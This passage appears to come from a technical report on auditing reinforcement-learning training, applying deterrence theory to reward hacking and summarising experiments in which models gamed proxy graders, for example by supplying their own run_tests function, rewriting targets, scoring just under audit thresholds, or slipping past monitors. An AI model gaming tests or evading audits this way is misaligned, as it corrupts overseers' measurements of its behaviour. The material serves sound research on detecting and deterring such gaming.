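Reusable holdouts are meant to slow this process. In one method, Thresholdout, the developer has an open sample and a sealed one. When the developer asks a question, a program compares the answers from the two samples. If they roughly agree, the developer sees only the open sample's answer. Otherwise, the developer sees the sealed sample's answer with random noise added. The developer therefore learns little about the sealed sample unless the open one has become misleading. But the noise has to be large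 enough to hide the influence of individual readings, and with a few hundred readings it would probably also hide differences of a few points.

For an audit of this size, it is simpler to reserve some of the readings for a final check. The laboratory could use 200 readings to monitor the run and choose a checkpoint, then have experts who took no part in the monitoring read 100 arguments from the chosen model, on dilemmas the laboratory has never used before. With accurate auditors, an estimated flaw rate of 20% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. If the laboratory resumes training because of the result, it will need new dilemmas and another 100 readings for the next final check.

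## Deterrence theory: when an audit changes what a model learns

The sampling calculations assume a fixed flaw rate and show how well experts can measure it. An audit might also lower that rate, if the chance of being checked makes gaming the proxy no longer worthwhile. Economists have modelled this effect for crime and tax evasion since the 1960s, and some of their findings apply to training.

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, treats an offence as an ordinary choice. People offend if they expect more from it than from spending their time and resources on something else. For someone indifferent to risk, this reduces to a simple rule. Let p be the probability of detection (the audit rate, in this section), F the penalty and g the gain from the offence. The offence stops paying when

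p × F > g

If offenders are indifferent to risk, only the product of the detection probability p and the penalty F matters, so a rare severe penalty deters as well as a frequent mild one. Becker pointed out that catching offenders takes police and court time, whereas a fine only transfers money. The cheapest policy is therefore a tiny chance of detection and an enormous fine.

In the hospital example, the argument with the missing step scored 1.0 and the more careful one scored 0.8, so the gain from gaming was 0.2. If experts read 0.15% of arguments, the penalty must exceed 133 to outweigh that gain, on a scale where full marks are worth 1. If they read 5%, a penalty just above 4 is enough, but they have to read 10,000 arguments, which costs roughly $83,000 to $117,000 in pay. By Becker's reasoning, the larger penalty is better because it costs the laboratory nothing.

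### The inspection game

Becker's rule takes the probability of detection as fixed. Real inspectors decide how often to look, and looking is wasted effort if everyone is behaving. Game theorists call this situation an inspection game. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies it to two language models, a solver that writes answers and an auditor that decides which answers to send for a closer check.

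The solver gets a lower reward if its answer fails a check than if the answer passes or nobody checks it. If F is the difference and g is the gain from misbehaving, then

solver's margin = p × F − g

Good behaviour pays when this margin is positive, which is Becker's rule again. The auditor gains c for catching a bad answer, loses w for auditing a good one, and pays k for every audit. If a is the share of answers that are good, the expected payoff from an audit is

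auditor's margin = (1 − a) × c − a × w − k

The two sides can chase each other in circles. Without audits, gaming pays. Once the solver games, auditing pays. Frequent audits make good behaviour pay, and then auditing is a waste again. The game has one equilibrium, in which both sides mix their behaviour at rates that leave the other side with nothing to gain by changing. Setting each margin to zero gives

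audit rate = g / F

share of good answers = (c − k) / (c + w)

Suppose g is 1, F is 5, c is 4, and k and w are both 1. The auditor then checks 20% of answers, and 60% of answers are good. If the designer raises F to 20, the audit rate falls to 5%, but the share of good answers stays at 60%. The designer can raise that share only by changing the auditor's payoffs. For example, raising c from 4 to 9 increases it to 80%.

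The paradox of penalties is the claim that harsher sentences lead the police to enforce the law less often and leave the crime rate unchanged. Tsebelis (1990) argued for it in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* and concluded that a government that wants less crime must change what the police gain from enforcement.

The paradox assumes that inspectors respond fully to the other side's incentives, but people may not. Rauhut and Junker (2009) ran two laboratory experiments on it and gave their conclusion in the title, *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*. A 2016 paper, *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?*, objects that the two sides' payoffs are not independent, especially in tax evasion. For instance, a tax authority that keeps the fines gains more from each catch when fines rise. In the formulas above, c then rises with F,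 and so does the share of good answers.

A laboratory can also avoid the paradox by committing to an audit rate in advance. In *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) use the term leadership for an inspector announcing a strategy and being bound by it. With F at 5, a guaranteed audit rate slightly above 20% makes good behaviour always the better choice for the model. Without that commitment, the auditor would audit almost as often, but only 60% of the answers would be good.

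Expert auditors paid by the hour have no reason to cut back when they find nothing, but whoever controls their budget does. After several clean audits, the money will look wasted, although the audits may be the reason for the clean results. An auditor that is itself a model in training can also cut back. In the coding experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, one auditor almost stopped checking after the solver improved. *Commitment versus flexibility in enforcement games*, by Leshem and Tabbach, compares committing to a level of enforcement in advance with setting it after seeing how much people break the rules. A laboratory could combine the two by guaranteeing a minimum audit rate and reading more whenever the results look bad.

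### Training without foresight

A model in training doesn't anticipate audits as a taxpayer does, and the formulas above don't require it to. Agarwal and colleagues call a model "incentivized" towards a behaviour only if the training signal makes that behaviour more likely, whether or not the model reasons about rewards.

Under a strictly held-out audit, no expert's grade affects the reward, so F is zero and the solver's margin is −g at any audit rate. Even if the experts read all 200,000 arguments and objected to every one that left out the step, the updates would still favour those arguments.

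Information about audits in a model's training text or prompt could lead it to write more carefully when experts seem likely to read its arguments. A held-out audit does not reinforce this care because it gives no reward for it. If the prompt reveals which arguments the experts will read, the audited sample no longer represents the rest.

If the laboratory puts audit results into the reward, deterrence works differently than it does with people. The threat has no effect until auditors have caught and penalised some gamed arguments. But the model uses the same weights for all its arguments, so a penalty for one can reduce similar gaming in others that nobody reads. The effect outlasts the audits if training also stops, because the weights no longer change. If training continues without audits, gaming earns reward again and can return.

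Becker's substitution of harsher penalties for frequent audits is also less reliable in training. Group-relative policy optimisation, a common training method, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and usually divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that one of eight answers to a dilemma is gamed and the other seven have equal rewards. The gamed answer's rescaled score is about +2.5 if nobody audits it. If an audit deducts more than the gaming gained, the score is about −2.5, whether the penalty was 2 or 2,000. On average, the updates then discourage gaming only if auditors read more than half of such answers. In practice the other seven rewards will vary, which lowers that threshold, but the rescaling still limits the effect of any single penalty.

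If the laboratory leaves out the division by the standard deviation, a penalty keeps its full size, and a few heavily penalised arguments may dominate the updates they appear in. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, give this as part of the reason frequent mild audits worked better in their experiments than rare severe ones with the same expected fine.

### Deterring the developer

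A held-out audit can still influence training through the developers. If they expect a failed audit to stop a release or a training run, they have a reason to write a better rubric or to end training before the proxy's grades diverge from the experts'. The model then learns something different, even though the experts' grades never enter its reward.

Becker's rule applies to this choice too, with much more favourable numbers. The chance that experts read any particular argument is 0.15%, but developers care about the chance that the whole audit detects a bad model. In the previous section, 290 readings at each of two checkpoints gave an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the flaw rate from 20% to 30%. Suppose a careless rubric causes such a rise but saves the developers G, and they lose L if the audit stops the run. A careful team also faces a false alarm about 5% of the time, so carelessness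 raises the chance of a stop by 75 percentage points. Carelessness is therefore no longer worthwhile when L is more than about 1.3 times G. With 150 readings at each checkpoint, the chance of detection is 52% and L must be more than about 2.1 times G, but losing a training run could easily cost that much.

This is an inference from the theory, and it assumes that a failed audit stops the run. OpenAI released the GPT-4o update even though its expert testers felt uneasy about it. A team that has seen this happen will expect L to be small, even if sampling improves.

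The inspection game helps explain why a company might hesitate to stop a run. Somebody has to order the stop, and the larger the loss, the less that person may want to order it. A severe consequence can therefore deter less than a milder one that managers would actually impose, such as a two-week delay while the team revises the rubric. Tsebelis's advice to change the enforcers' payoffs suggests giving the decision to someone whose targets don't depend on the release. Writing down before the run which audit result stops it would also help.

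Foresight also has a disadvantage. Developers who know the auditors can tune the rubric to the auditors' preferences, or train more heavily on the kinds of dilemma they expect in the audit. They can thus prepare a model for a held-out audit that the model itself can't plan for. Keeping the audit dilemmas secret until training ends makes this harder.

### Auditors who make mistakes

So far, auditors have penalised every gamed argument they read and no others. Now suppose the laboratory puts audit results into the reward, and its auditors have a detection rate of s for gamed arguments and a false-alarm rate of f for sound ones. A sound argument loses p × f × F in expected reward. A gamed one gains g but loses p × s × F. Gaming stops paying when the second loss exceeds the first by more than g:

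p × F × (s − f) > g

*Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (Rizzolli and Stanca, 2012) gives the equivalent condition for courts and traces the idea to a 1986 paper by Png. Convicting the innocent reduces the benefit of being honest, which for risk-neutral people weakens deterrence exactly as much as acquitting the guilty does. In the paper's laboratory experiments, where participants could steal from one another, wrongful convictions weakened deterrence more than wrongful acquittals did, a difference that expected-utility theory could explain. Training that maximizes average reward is risk-neutral, so the two kinds of error should count equally there.

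The table shows the penalty at which gaming breaks even, for a gain of 1 and an audit rate of 5%. The last column shows the expected reward a sound argument loses at that penalty.

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Penalty | Loss for a sound argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 20 | 0 |
| 80% | 10% | 29 | 0.14 |
| 70% | 20% | 40 | 0.40 |
| 60% | 22.5% | 53 | 0.60 |
| 45% | 22.5% | 89 | 1.00 |

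The bottom two rows use the error rates from the previous section, before and after the model's flaws became more persuasive. In the last row, a sound argument loses as much from false alarms as a gamed argument gains from gaming.

Only more accurate auditors reduce this loss. More auditing doesn't, because the loss at the break-even penalty is g × f/(s − f), which doesn't depend on the audit rate. If the laboratory audits twice as many arguments, it can halve the penalty, but the penalty will then fall on sound arguments twice as often.

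Agarwal and colleagues also allow for mistakes by the solver. A model that training has moved towards sound arguments can still produce some flawed ones by accident, and vice versa. If such accidents reverse the outcome 10% of the time, the left side of the condition shrinks by a fifth, and the break-even penalty for the auditors in the third row rises from 40 to 50.

Choosing which arguments the auditors read can help much more. *The effect of type-1 error on deterrence* (Lando and Mungan, 2018) points out that wrongful convictions affect deterrence less if lawful acts seldom come to court. Suppose a fifth of the arguments are gamed, and a screening model sends the experts 15% of those but only 2.5% of the sound ones. The overall audit rate is still 5%. If the experts still penalize 70% of the gamed arguments they read and 20% of the sound ones, the break-even penalty falls from 40 to 10,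 and the expected loss for a sound argument falls from 0.4 to 0.05.

But the screen must be able to detect gaming, and a model that has learned to fool the proxy may fool the screen too. If the screen sends the experts 1% of gamed arguments and 6% of sound ones, the overall rate is again 5%, but sound arguments now attract more penalties than gamed ones, so raising the penalty makes gaming more attractive. Agarwal and colleagues propose also sending the judge a random share of the unflagged answers, chosen only after the answer and the flag are fixed. This gives every answer some chance of review, though they note that the chance may be too small to deter gaming.

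### Learning the auditors' tastes

False alarms rarely fall evenly on sound arguments. Auditors may be quicker to fault an unfamiliar style or a verdict they dislike, and the model can learn to avoid whatever they flag. Losing the same 0.4 on every sound argument would do little harm, because the updates depend on how answers compare with one another.

In the hospital case, suppose the auditors tend to think the family should know. Half of the sound arguments and half of the gamed ones reach that verdict, and the auditors are more lenient with those arguments. Their average detection and false-alarm rates are still 70% and 20%, the audit rate is 5%, and the penalty is 40.

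| Argument | Share flagged when read | Expected penalty | Net effect on reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, for telling the family | 5% | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Sound, for staying silent | 35% | 0.7 | −0.7 |
| Gamed, for telling the family | 50% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Gamed, for staying silent | 90% | 1.8 | −0.8 |

On average, gaming neither raises nor lowers the reward, as the formula predicts. But a gamed argument for the verdict the auditors prefer gets the highest reward. A sound argument for staying silent gets 0.6 less than an equally sound one for telling the family, so the updates push the model towards the auditors' preferred verdict even when its reasoning was already good.

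A harsher penalty solves only half of this problem. When the penalty is above about 44, a sound argument for telling the family gets a higher reward than a gamed one. But raising the penalty to that level also widens the gap between the two sound arguments from 0.6 to 0.67, and raising it further widens the gap more.

Something similar happens with automatic graders. Wang and colleagues trained models against two reward models that couldn't check facts. One rewarded confident detail, and the models trained on it made up details. The other rewarded displays of diligence, and the models trained on it learned to explain how to look up an answer instead of giving it. Philosophers can check arguments much more thoroughly than those graders could check facts, but where they can't tell a sound argument from a gamed one, the penalty can teach a model only their preferences.

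A laboratory can balance opposing tastes by rotating its auditors. If half of them lean towards telling the family and the other half lean equally towards silence, they flag sound arguments for the two verdicts at the same average rate, and the gap of 0.6 disappears. A taste that all the auditors share remains in the reward. It will also distort a separate held-out audit if the experts who grade that audit have the same taste, because they may mistake a model that has learned to please people like them for one that argues better.

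## Training experiments with audits in the reward

Two studies from October 2026 tested deterrence theory by putting audits into a language model's reward and observing what the model learned. Both used a gold judge as the auditor. A gold judge is an automatic grader that is stronger than the proxy and whose grades are treated as the measure of true quality. Because the grading was automatic, the studies could run thousands of audits without hiring anyone.

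### Rare severe fines and frequent mild ones

Wang and colleagues trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters to answer general requests. The proxy was a reward model of the same size, and the gold judge was the average of two larger reward models. Training took 600 steps, with eight answers to each of 64 prompts per step, or about 307,000 answers in all.

They call the amount by which an answer's proxy score exceeds its gold score its rent. An answer that escaped the audit kept its proxy score as its reward. An audited answer received

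reward = gold score − F × (rent above a tolerance)

where F sets the size of the fine. The tolerance was high enough to cover 90% of answers from before reinforcement learning. Random audits reached 2%, 5% or 20% of answers, with F at 50, 20 or 5. The audit rate times F was therefore always 1, and on Becker's reasoning all three versions should deter equally well.

Audits put the gold score into the reward, so Wang and colleagues did not rely on that score to measure the results. They had two language models from another family compare the model's answers to 300 prompts before and after reinforcement learning. The win rate is the share of prompts on which these judges preferred the trained model's answer. The table gives averages over two or three runs.

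| Audits | Share audited | F | Win rate | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 0.666 | 1.67 |
| Random, rare and severe | 2% | 50 | 0.672 | 1.72 |
| Random | 5% | 20 | 0.709 | 1.71 |
| Random, frequent and mild | 20% | 5 | 0.714 | 1.90 |
| Random, without a fine | 5% | 0 | 0.680 | 1.73 |
| Targeted | 8.2% | 20 | 0.731 | 1.67 |
| Gold score for every answer | 100% | – | 0.757 | 2.24 |

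Across the three versions with random audits and a fine, the win rate rose by 0.039 for each tenfold increase in the audit rate (95% interval 0.016 to 0.065). Auditing 20% of answers achieved just over half of the improvement from using the gold score for every answer, and auditing 2% achieved about 7% of it. Two cheaper remedies, a length penalty and taking the lower of two proxy scores, produced worse models than training without audits.

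Wang and colleagues attribute part of the slope to the variance of the training signal, because a few heavily penalized answers can dominate an update. The lowest advantage (an answer's reward relative to the other answers to the same prompt) was −28.7 with a 2% audit rate, −7.5 with a 20% rate and −1.3 without audits.

Some of the slope may also be ordinary deterrence and not a special effect of certainty, because the reward formula penalized rent more under frequent audits even though the expected fine was the same. An audit subtracts the fine and also removes the rent from the reward, because the gold score replaces the proxy score. One more unit of rent above the tolerance therefore raises the reward by 1 if the answer isn't audited and lowers it by F if it is. At audit rate p, the expected change is (1 − p) − p × F, which equals −p when p × F is 1. The expected loss from that extra unit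 was therefore 0.02 at the lowest audit rate and 0.2 at the highest.

Frequent audits also put more gold scores into the reward, which could improve a model even if the audits deter nothing. Wang and colleagues tested this with a version without a fine, which they call a back tax because an audit only removes the rent an answer had gained. It raised the win rate by 0.014, against 0.043 for the same audit rate with a fine, so the fine seems to account for about two-thirds of the benefit. They ran this control only at a 5% audit rate. At 20%, the reward contains four times as many gold scores, and nobody knows how much of the improvement came from the fines.

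### Auditing suspicious answers

In the targeted version, a reward model from a different family also scored every answer, and answers were audited when the proxy's score was higher by more than a fixed threshold. Wang and colleagues set the threshold to select 5% of answers from before training. The two scores differed more as training changed the model, and 8.2% of answers were eventually audited.

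Targeted audits had the highest win rate of any partial scheme, but they used more audits than the random scheme at 5%. Per thousand audits, the two schemes raised the win rate by almost the same amount, 0.0026 for targeted and 0.0028 for random. The targeted scheme's overall lead of 0.023 has an interval from −0.010 to 0.053, so it could be due to chance.

With a fixed audit threshold, the model could also learn to avoid audits by scoring just below it. Tax economists look for similar evasion by checking whether unusually many returns fall just under a limit. Wang and colleagues applied this test to their training answers and found 3.7% more answers just below the threshold than a smooth curve through the neighbouring scores predicted. Under random audits, which have no threshold to avoid, the excess was 0.1%. This is at most weak evidence that the model learned the rule, because the interval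 for the difference runs from −0.2% to 7.6%, which includes zero, and the overall audit rate rose, whereas large-scale evasion would have lowered it.

### One hack in a group of four

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, studied hacks that are much easier to identify. They trained a four-billion-parameter model on LeetCode programming problems, in an environment that an earlier project, *Steering RL Training*, had built with a deliberate loophole. The gold judge is the problem's real test suite. The proxy check runs a function called run_tests, and an answer can pass by including its own version of that function. Before training on these problems, the model did this or attempted it in 0.09% of answers. Without any intervention, it learned the hack within about 80 to 100 training steps.

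An answer gets a reward of 3.5 if it passes the proxy check and 0.5 if it fails but compiles. Training uses group-relative policy optimisation, as in the previous section, including the division by the group's standard deviation.

In a group of four answers with one hack and three honest failures, the rewards are 3.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. Their average is 1.25 and their standard deviation is 1.5, so the hack's advantage is (3.5 − 1.25)/1.5, or +1.5, and each failure's is −0.5. If three of the four answers are hacks, the average rises to 2.75 and each hack's advantage falls to +0.5. Training therefore reinforces a hack most strongly when few other answers to the same problem pass.

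If an audit catches the single hack and gives it the failing grade of 0.5, all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero, and the group has no effect on the model. The audit removes the reward for hacking but does not discourage it. Li and colleagues instead give a caught hack a reflected penalty, which is as far below the failing grade as the passing grade is above it, or −2.5 in this example. The average reward becomes −0.25, the hack's advantage is −1.5, and each failure's advantage is +0.5, exactly the reverse of the unaudited update.

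A failing grade can discourage a hack if another answer in the group is correct, because the correct answer then scores higher than the hack. The table also includes a group with one hack, one correct answer and two failures.

| Treatment of the hack | Its advantage beside three failures | Its advantage beside one correct answer and two failures |
|---|---|---|
| Not caught | +1.50 | +0.87 |
| Caught, failing grade of 0.5 | 0 | −0.50 |
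| Caught, reflected penalty of −2.5 | −1.50 | −1.22 |

By the same arithmetic, an audit has the most effect per reading when few answers in a group pass. If a group has one hack and three failures, reading the hack changes its advantage by 3. If it has three hacks and one failure, reading all three hacks moves each from +0.5 to −0.5, so it takes three readings to produce the same total change. Li and colleagues therefore audit whole groups, starting with those that have the fewest passing answers, until the budget runs out.

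If all four answers are hacks, their advantages are zero both before and after the audit, whatever the penalty. This would happen with a model that always leaves out the same step when it argues about the hospital, because no answer in the group would include that step. Audits in the reward therefore have to begin while some answers still lack the flaw.

### Results on the programming problems

Li and colleagues started every run from a model that already hacked in 24% of its answers, and trained it for 40 more steps (10,240 answers). Every scheme in the table except the run without audits used the reflected penalty and checked about a third of the answers that passed the proxy test. Each range covers three runs.

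| Audits | Hacks in the last ten steps | Gold-judge readings |
|---|---|---|
| None (one run) | 53% | 0 |
| Groups with the fewest passes first | 0–0.2% | 1,314–1,385 |
| Groups in random order | 36–52% | 2,451–2,714 |
| Single answers at random | 46–56% | about 2,650 on average |

Targeted audits removed almost all hacking within about ten steps, while random audits left it nearly as common as it was without audits. Targeted audits also needed only about half as many readings, because the number of readings was set as a share of passing answers, and hacks stopped adding to that total. In the first five steps, 55% to 63% of targeted readings detected a hack, compared with 44% to 46% for random groups.

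The share of correct answers was about the same under targeted and random-group audits. But at the end of training with random-group audits, 84% to 95% of answers contained their own test function, including most of the correct ones. Including one makes no difference to the outcome on an easy problem, so someone who measured only accuracy would have seen little sign that the model attempted the hack almost every time.

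The size of the penalty mattered as much as the choice of groups. In single runs that audited the eight groups with the fewest passes at each step, 46% of answers were hacks with a failing grade and 0.04% with the reflected penalty. Across three runs that audited every passing answer, a failing grade still left between 1% and 21% of late answers as hacks. In *Steering RL Training*, hacking similarly rose to 0.9% of answers even when perfect detection was used to drop every hack from training, while penalties held it at about zero.

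### Why random audits worked in one study and failed in the other

The two studies set very different penalties, which may be why they seem to disagree about random audits. A reflected penalty subtracts twice the hack's gain when an audit catches it. On LeetCode, a hack gains 3 over an honest failure and loses 6 if caught. With a third of passing answers audited, the expected loss is 2, so hacking still yielded more reward on average than failing honestly. Random audits with a reflected penalty can deter hacking only if they catch more than half of all hacks.

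Li and colleagues also trained a three-billion-parameter model on Countdown-Code, a task that involves combining given numbers to reach a target number. The proxy check reads the target from the model's own solution file, so the model can pass by rewriting the target there. A hack earns 1 more in reward than a well-formed failure and loses 2 if caught, and the audit budget covered 28% of passing answers. Random-group audits failed here too. In another version, they audited single answers at random and divided the penalty for a caught hack by the audit rate, which raised it from 2 to about 7.1.

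The table compares these cases with the random audits of Wang and colleagues, where the gain is one more unit of rent above the tolerance and the loss is that unit plus the fine.

| Random audits | Audit rate | Gain | Loss if caught | Expected loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 2% | 1 | 51 | 1.02 | Win rate 0.672 |
| Wang and colleagues | 5% | 1 | 21 | 1.05 | Win rate 0.709 |
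| Wang and colleagues | 20% | 1 | 6 | 1.20 | Win rate 0.714 |
| Li and colleagues, LeetCode | 33% | 3 | 6 | 2.0 | 36–56% hacks |
| Li and colleagues, Countdown-Code | 28% | 1 | 2 | 0.56 | 50% hacks |
| The same, with a scaled penalty | 28% | 1 | 7.1 | 2.0 | Under 1% hacks |

Random audits failed in the two cases where the expected loss was smaller than the gain. They helped in the other four, though very little at 2%. These results fit Becker's rule well but don't prove it, because the cases differ in too many other ways, including the kind of hack and the measure of success.

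Targeting the right groups can avoid the problem. The targeted scheme audits every passing answer in the groups it selects, so it is certain to catch any hack there and make its advantage negative. The hacks that escape are in groups with many passes, where they earn little reinforcement. The scheme still needs a minimum budget. When Li and colleagues audited 10% of passing answers, hacks made up 40% of late answers in one run and 45% in another. At 20%, hacking almost disappeared again.

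They also tested this explanation directly. Before training, they added up the advantages that hacks would receive under a given audit scheme, and predicted that hacking would persist if the sum was positive and die out if it was negative. The prediction was right in 33 of 39 runs, and in 13 of the 16 where they had recorded it in advance. The size of the sum was less useful. A scheme designed to make it more negative did worse in training than taking the groups with the fewest passes.

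The two studies also used different targeting rules. Wang and colleagues looked for answers likely to have high rent, while Li and colleagues looked for groups in which a penalty would change the model most. Neither team tried the other's rule. In Wang and colleagues' study, random audits already made rent slightly unprofitable, so targeting could add less.

### What a noisy correction costs

On Countdown-Code, scaling up the penalty in random audits instead of targeting the audits removed the hacks but produced a weaker model. On 1,000 new puzzles, models trained with scaled penalties on single random answers were 6.1 to 11.8 percentage points less accurate than models trained with targeted audits, for about the same number of readings. In the worst of the three runs, accuracy was roughly 41% instead of 52%.

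Another method audits whole groups at random and scales up the resulting change in their advantages, so that the average update equals that of a full audit. It was 8.0 to 11.5 points less accurate than targeted audits. A full audit of every passing answer came within about two points of the targeted scheme in all three runs, so the average update wasn't the problem. Li and colleagues attribute the loss to the randomness of the correction and the way the audits were spread over the groups. In one run with the same method, giving groups with few passes a higher chance of an audit recovered 6.8 points. The loss fits Wang and colleagues' variance explanation.

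Random audits have worked in a simpler setting. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) trained a model with half a billion parameters to replace digits according to a rule, using a check that looked only at the last two digits. The prompt included a wrong answer that would pass. After ordinary training, 99.4% of answers passed but only 2.2% were correct. Randomly auditing a quarter of the passing answers raised the correct share to 95.2%. The method does not change the reward, but adds a separate update that makes caught hacks less likely. When Li and colleagues adapted it to Countdown-Code, hacking rose to 65%. Li and colleagues had to change the method to keep training stable, so their result is weak evidence against the original, but it doesn't suggest that the toy result carries over easily.

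### Auditors that make mistakes

Both October studies treat the gold judge as correct. *Steering RL Training* gives some idea of what happens when an auditor makes mistakes. Automatic monitors checked every answer during training, and the model lost reward when a monitor flagged one. When random errors reduced the labels' accuracy to 90%, hacking emerged in one run and averaged 15%. A language model acting as monitor was right only about half the time, but it flagged 85% to 95% of hacks, and penalizing the answers it flagged still gave some protection. However, the model being trained learned less about programming, probably because many answers that weren't hacks lost reward too.

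In the runs where hacking emerged, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points over training. The model may have learned to write hacks that the monitors missed, but there were too few of these runs to be sure.

The reflected penalty is also sensitive to missed flaws. Suppose experts read every passing answer in a LeetCode group but catch only 60% of the hacks, the detection rate assumed earlier for fallible auditors. A hack's expected reward is then 3.5 − 0.6 × 6, or −0.1, which is below the 0.5 for an honest failure. If persuasive writing lowers detection to 45%, the expected reward rises to 0.8, so a hack earns more than an honest failure even though experts read every passing answer. With a false-alarm rate of 22.5%, a correct answer would lose 1.35 on average. These calculations omit the division by the standard deviation, but they show that the penalty leaves little room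 for auditing errors.

Agarwal and colleagues trained the auditor as well as the solver. The solver, a coding model with seven billion parameters, could write a program or abstain. The auditor then tried to write a test that the program would fail, and the real tests determined which model was right. A controller adjusted both models' rewards during training according to how well the pair was doing. Wrong programs fell from 61.9% of all answers to 28.6% over the run, finishing 52% lower than the best alternative's 59.8%. That alternative also had an auditor, but with fixed rewards, so the improvement seems to come from adjusting the rewards and not from auditing alone.

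On a separate set of programming problems, the same model gave fewer wrong answers than one trained with fixed rewards (57% against 84%), but it abstained more often and solved fewer problems overall. Each method was run only once. Still, this behaviour would be a risk for moral arguments, where a model could avoid penalties by committing to very little.

None of these experiments used human auditors or moral arguments. The largest model had seven billion parameters, and larger models may find subtler hacks. Li and colleagues' runs covered only 40 steps after hacking had appeared, so hacking could return later. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) comes a little closer to persuasive prose. It adds medical conversations, in which a model can gain reward through flattery, and a biography-writing task. Both tasks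 use automatic monitors, and a flattering medical answer is still easier to identify than an argument with a missing premise.

### Two pools of graders

An audit whose results enter the reward is no longer a neutral measure. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, the best partial audit scheme depended on the measure used. By the gold score, it was random audits at 20%, and the model finished at 1.67 with or without targeted audits. The outside judges rated targeted audits best, and without those judges Wang and colleagues would have drawn a different conclusion about which audits to use.

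Li and colleagues measured hacking with the same test suite they used to impose the penalties. This is reasonable for programs, because a real test suite checks what the programmer wants. A similar measurement would be circular for moral arguments, because experts whose tastes the model has learned will flag fewer arguments at the end of training, and the laboratory will record an improvement whether or not the reasoning is better.

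The remedy is to divide the graders into two pools. The reward pool reads arguments during training, and its grades change the reward. The measurement pool consists of different people, who read a random sample of arguments about dilemmas the reward pool has never seen. Their grades never affect the reward, and the engineers who adjust it never see them. Both pools should read arguments from the start and end of training, so that the laboratory can compare how each pool's grades change.

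Suppose the reward pool flagged 30% of arguments at the start and flags 15% at the end, but the measurement pool's rate has fallen only from 30% to 28%. The model has probably learned the reward pool's tastes. With 290 readings at each checkpoint, the measurement pool's estimate of the change has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, which is small enough to rule out a 15-point improvement. A large fall in both pools' rates would be more encouraging, though both pools could still be missing the same flaws.

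A laboratory can't replace the measurement pool by examining its own training records more closely. Moya and colleagues proved that those records would look the same whether or not the answers that passed the proxy grader were correct, as long as the grader gave them the same scores. More scores from the same grader don't reveal what it fails to detect, but a person who reads the arguments can supply some of that information.

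A little evidence suggests that a second measure can stay informative after training against the first. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers trained models against probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to reduce harmfulness and dishonesty. New probes fitted after training still detected both traits about as well as in the original models, scoring 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This result may not carry over to philosophers in a measurement pool, because researchers can refit a probe to the trained model with fresh labelled examples but can't quickly retrain philosophers out of their existing habits.

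The measurement pool can reject a model without providing a better one. A reader's comment on *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* points out that a held-out test matters most when some of a developer's ideas work and others fail. If every training run fits the model to the reward pool's tastes, the measurement pool will reject every model, and the laboratory will have to change the reward.

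Measurement also costs far less than deterrence. Li and colleagues audited about 13% of all answers in their targeted scheme. At that rate, a run of 200,000 arguments would require 26,000 expert readings and roughly $220,000 to $300,000 in pay, whereas the measurement pool can compare two checkpoints for less than $7,000. A laboratory that can afford only 300 readings would audit at less than a tenth of the lowest rate Wang and colleagues tried, and even their lowest rate barely helped. Such a laboratory should put all its experts in the measurement pool and use a stronger language model for any audits that enter the reward.

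## Training experiments with outside judges

In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained models against learned reward models and showed that a gold judge's score rose and then fell as optimisation continued. Several teams have since tried the same design with rubric graders. A separate judge scores the model's answers but, unlike the audits in the previous section, never affects the reward. This is close to a held-out audit, except that the outside judge is usually another language model rather than a person.

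### Criteria the grader wrongly credits

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model separately on about 12,500 medical prompts and about 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. For each subject, they did one run with a weak proxy grader (GPT-4o-mini) and another with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). The outside judges were a panel of three models from different companies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On answers from the untrained model, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong grader agreed on 92% of both.

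The panel graded the same answers against the same rubrics as the proxy grader, so their disagreements didn't come from the choice of criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues call it a verifier failure when the proxy grader credits a criterion that the answer doesn't meet. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the proxy grader had newly credited since the last check and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

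| Run | Newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected |
|---|---|
| Medicine, weak grader | 39% at first, rising to 65% |
| Science, weak grader | 63% at first, rising to 75% |
| Medicine, strong grader | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| Science, strong grader | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

In medicine, about two-thirds of the new credit the weak grader was giving at the end of training was false. In larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the false share also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

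Mahmoud and colleagues had language models sort 53,447 of these false credits. In 36%, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the grader inferred something the answer never stated, and in 29% it accepted an answer that was on the right topic but didn't make the right claim. The weak grader made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions. All three could easily occur with moral arguments. For example, a grader might give the hospital argument credit for "answering an objection" when it only raises one.

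The panel makes mistakes too. On 200 medical and science prompts that human experts had marked, its members scored 79 to 81 on macro-F1, a measure out of 100 that gives equal weight to passes and fails. The weak grader scored 75 to 76, and the strong grader scored 80, about the same as the panel. Some of the steady 15% to 28% under the strong grader may therefore be the panel's errors, so the rise under the weak grader is much better evidence of hacking.

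### Criteria the rubric leaves out

Mahmoud and colleagues tested whether even a correctly applied rubric can reward worse answers. On 500 medical prompts, they had the panel compare answers from the untrained model with answers from the model trained with the strong grader, once with the rubric and once without it. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't.

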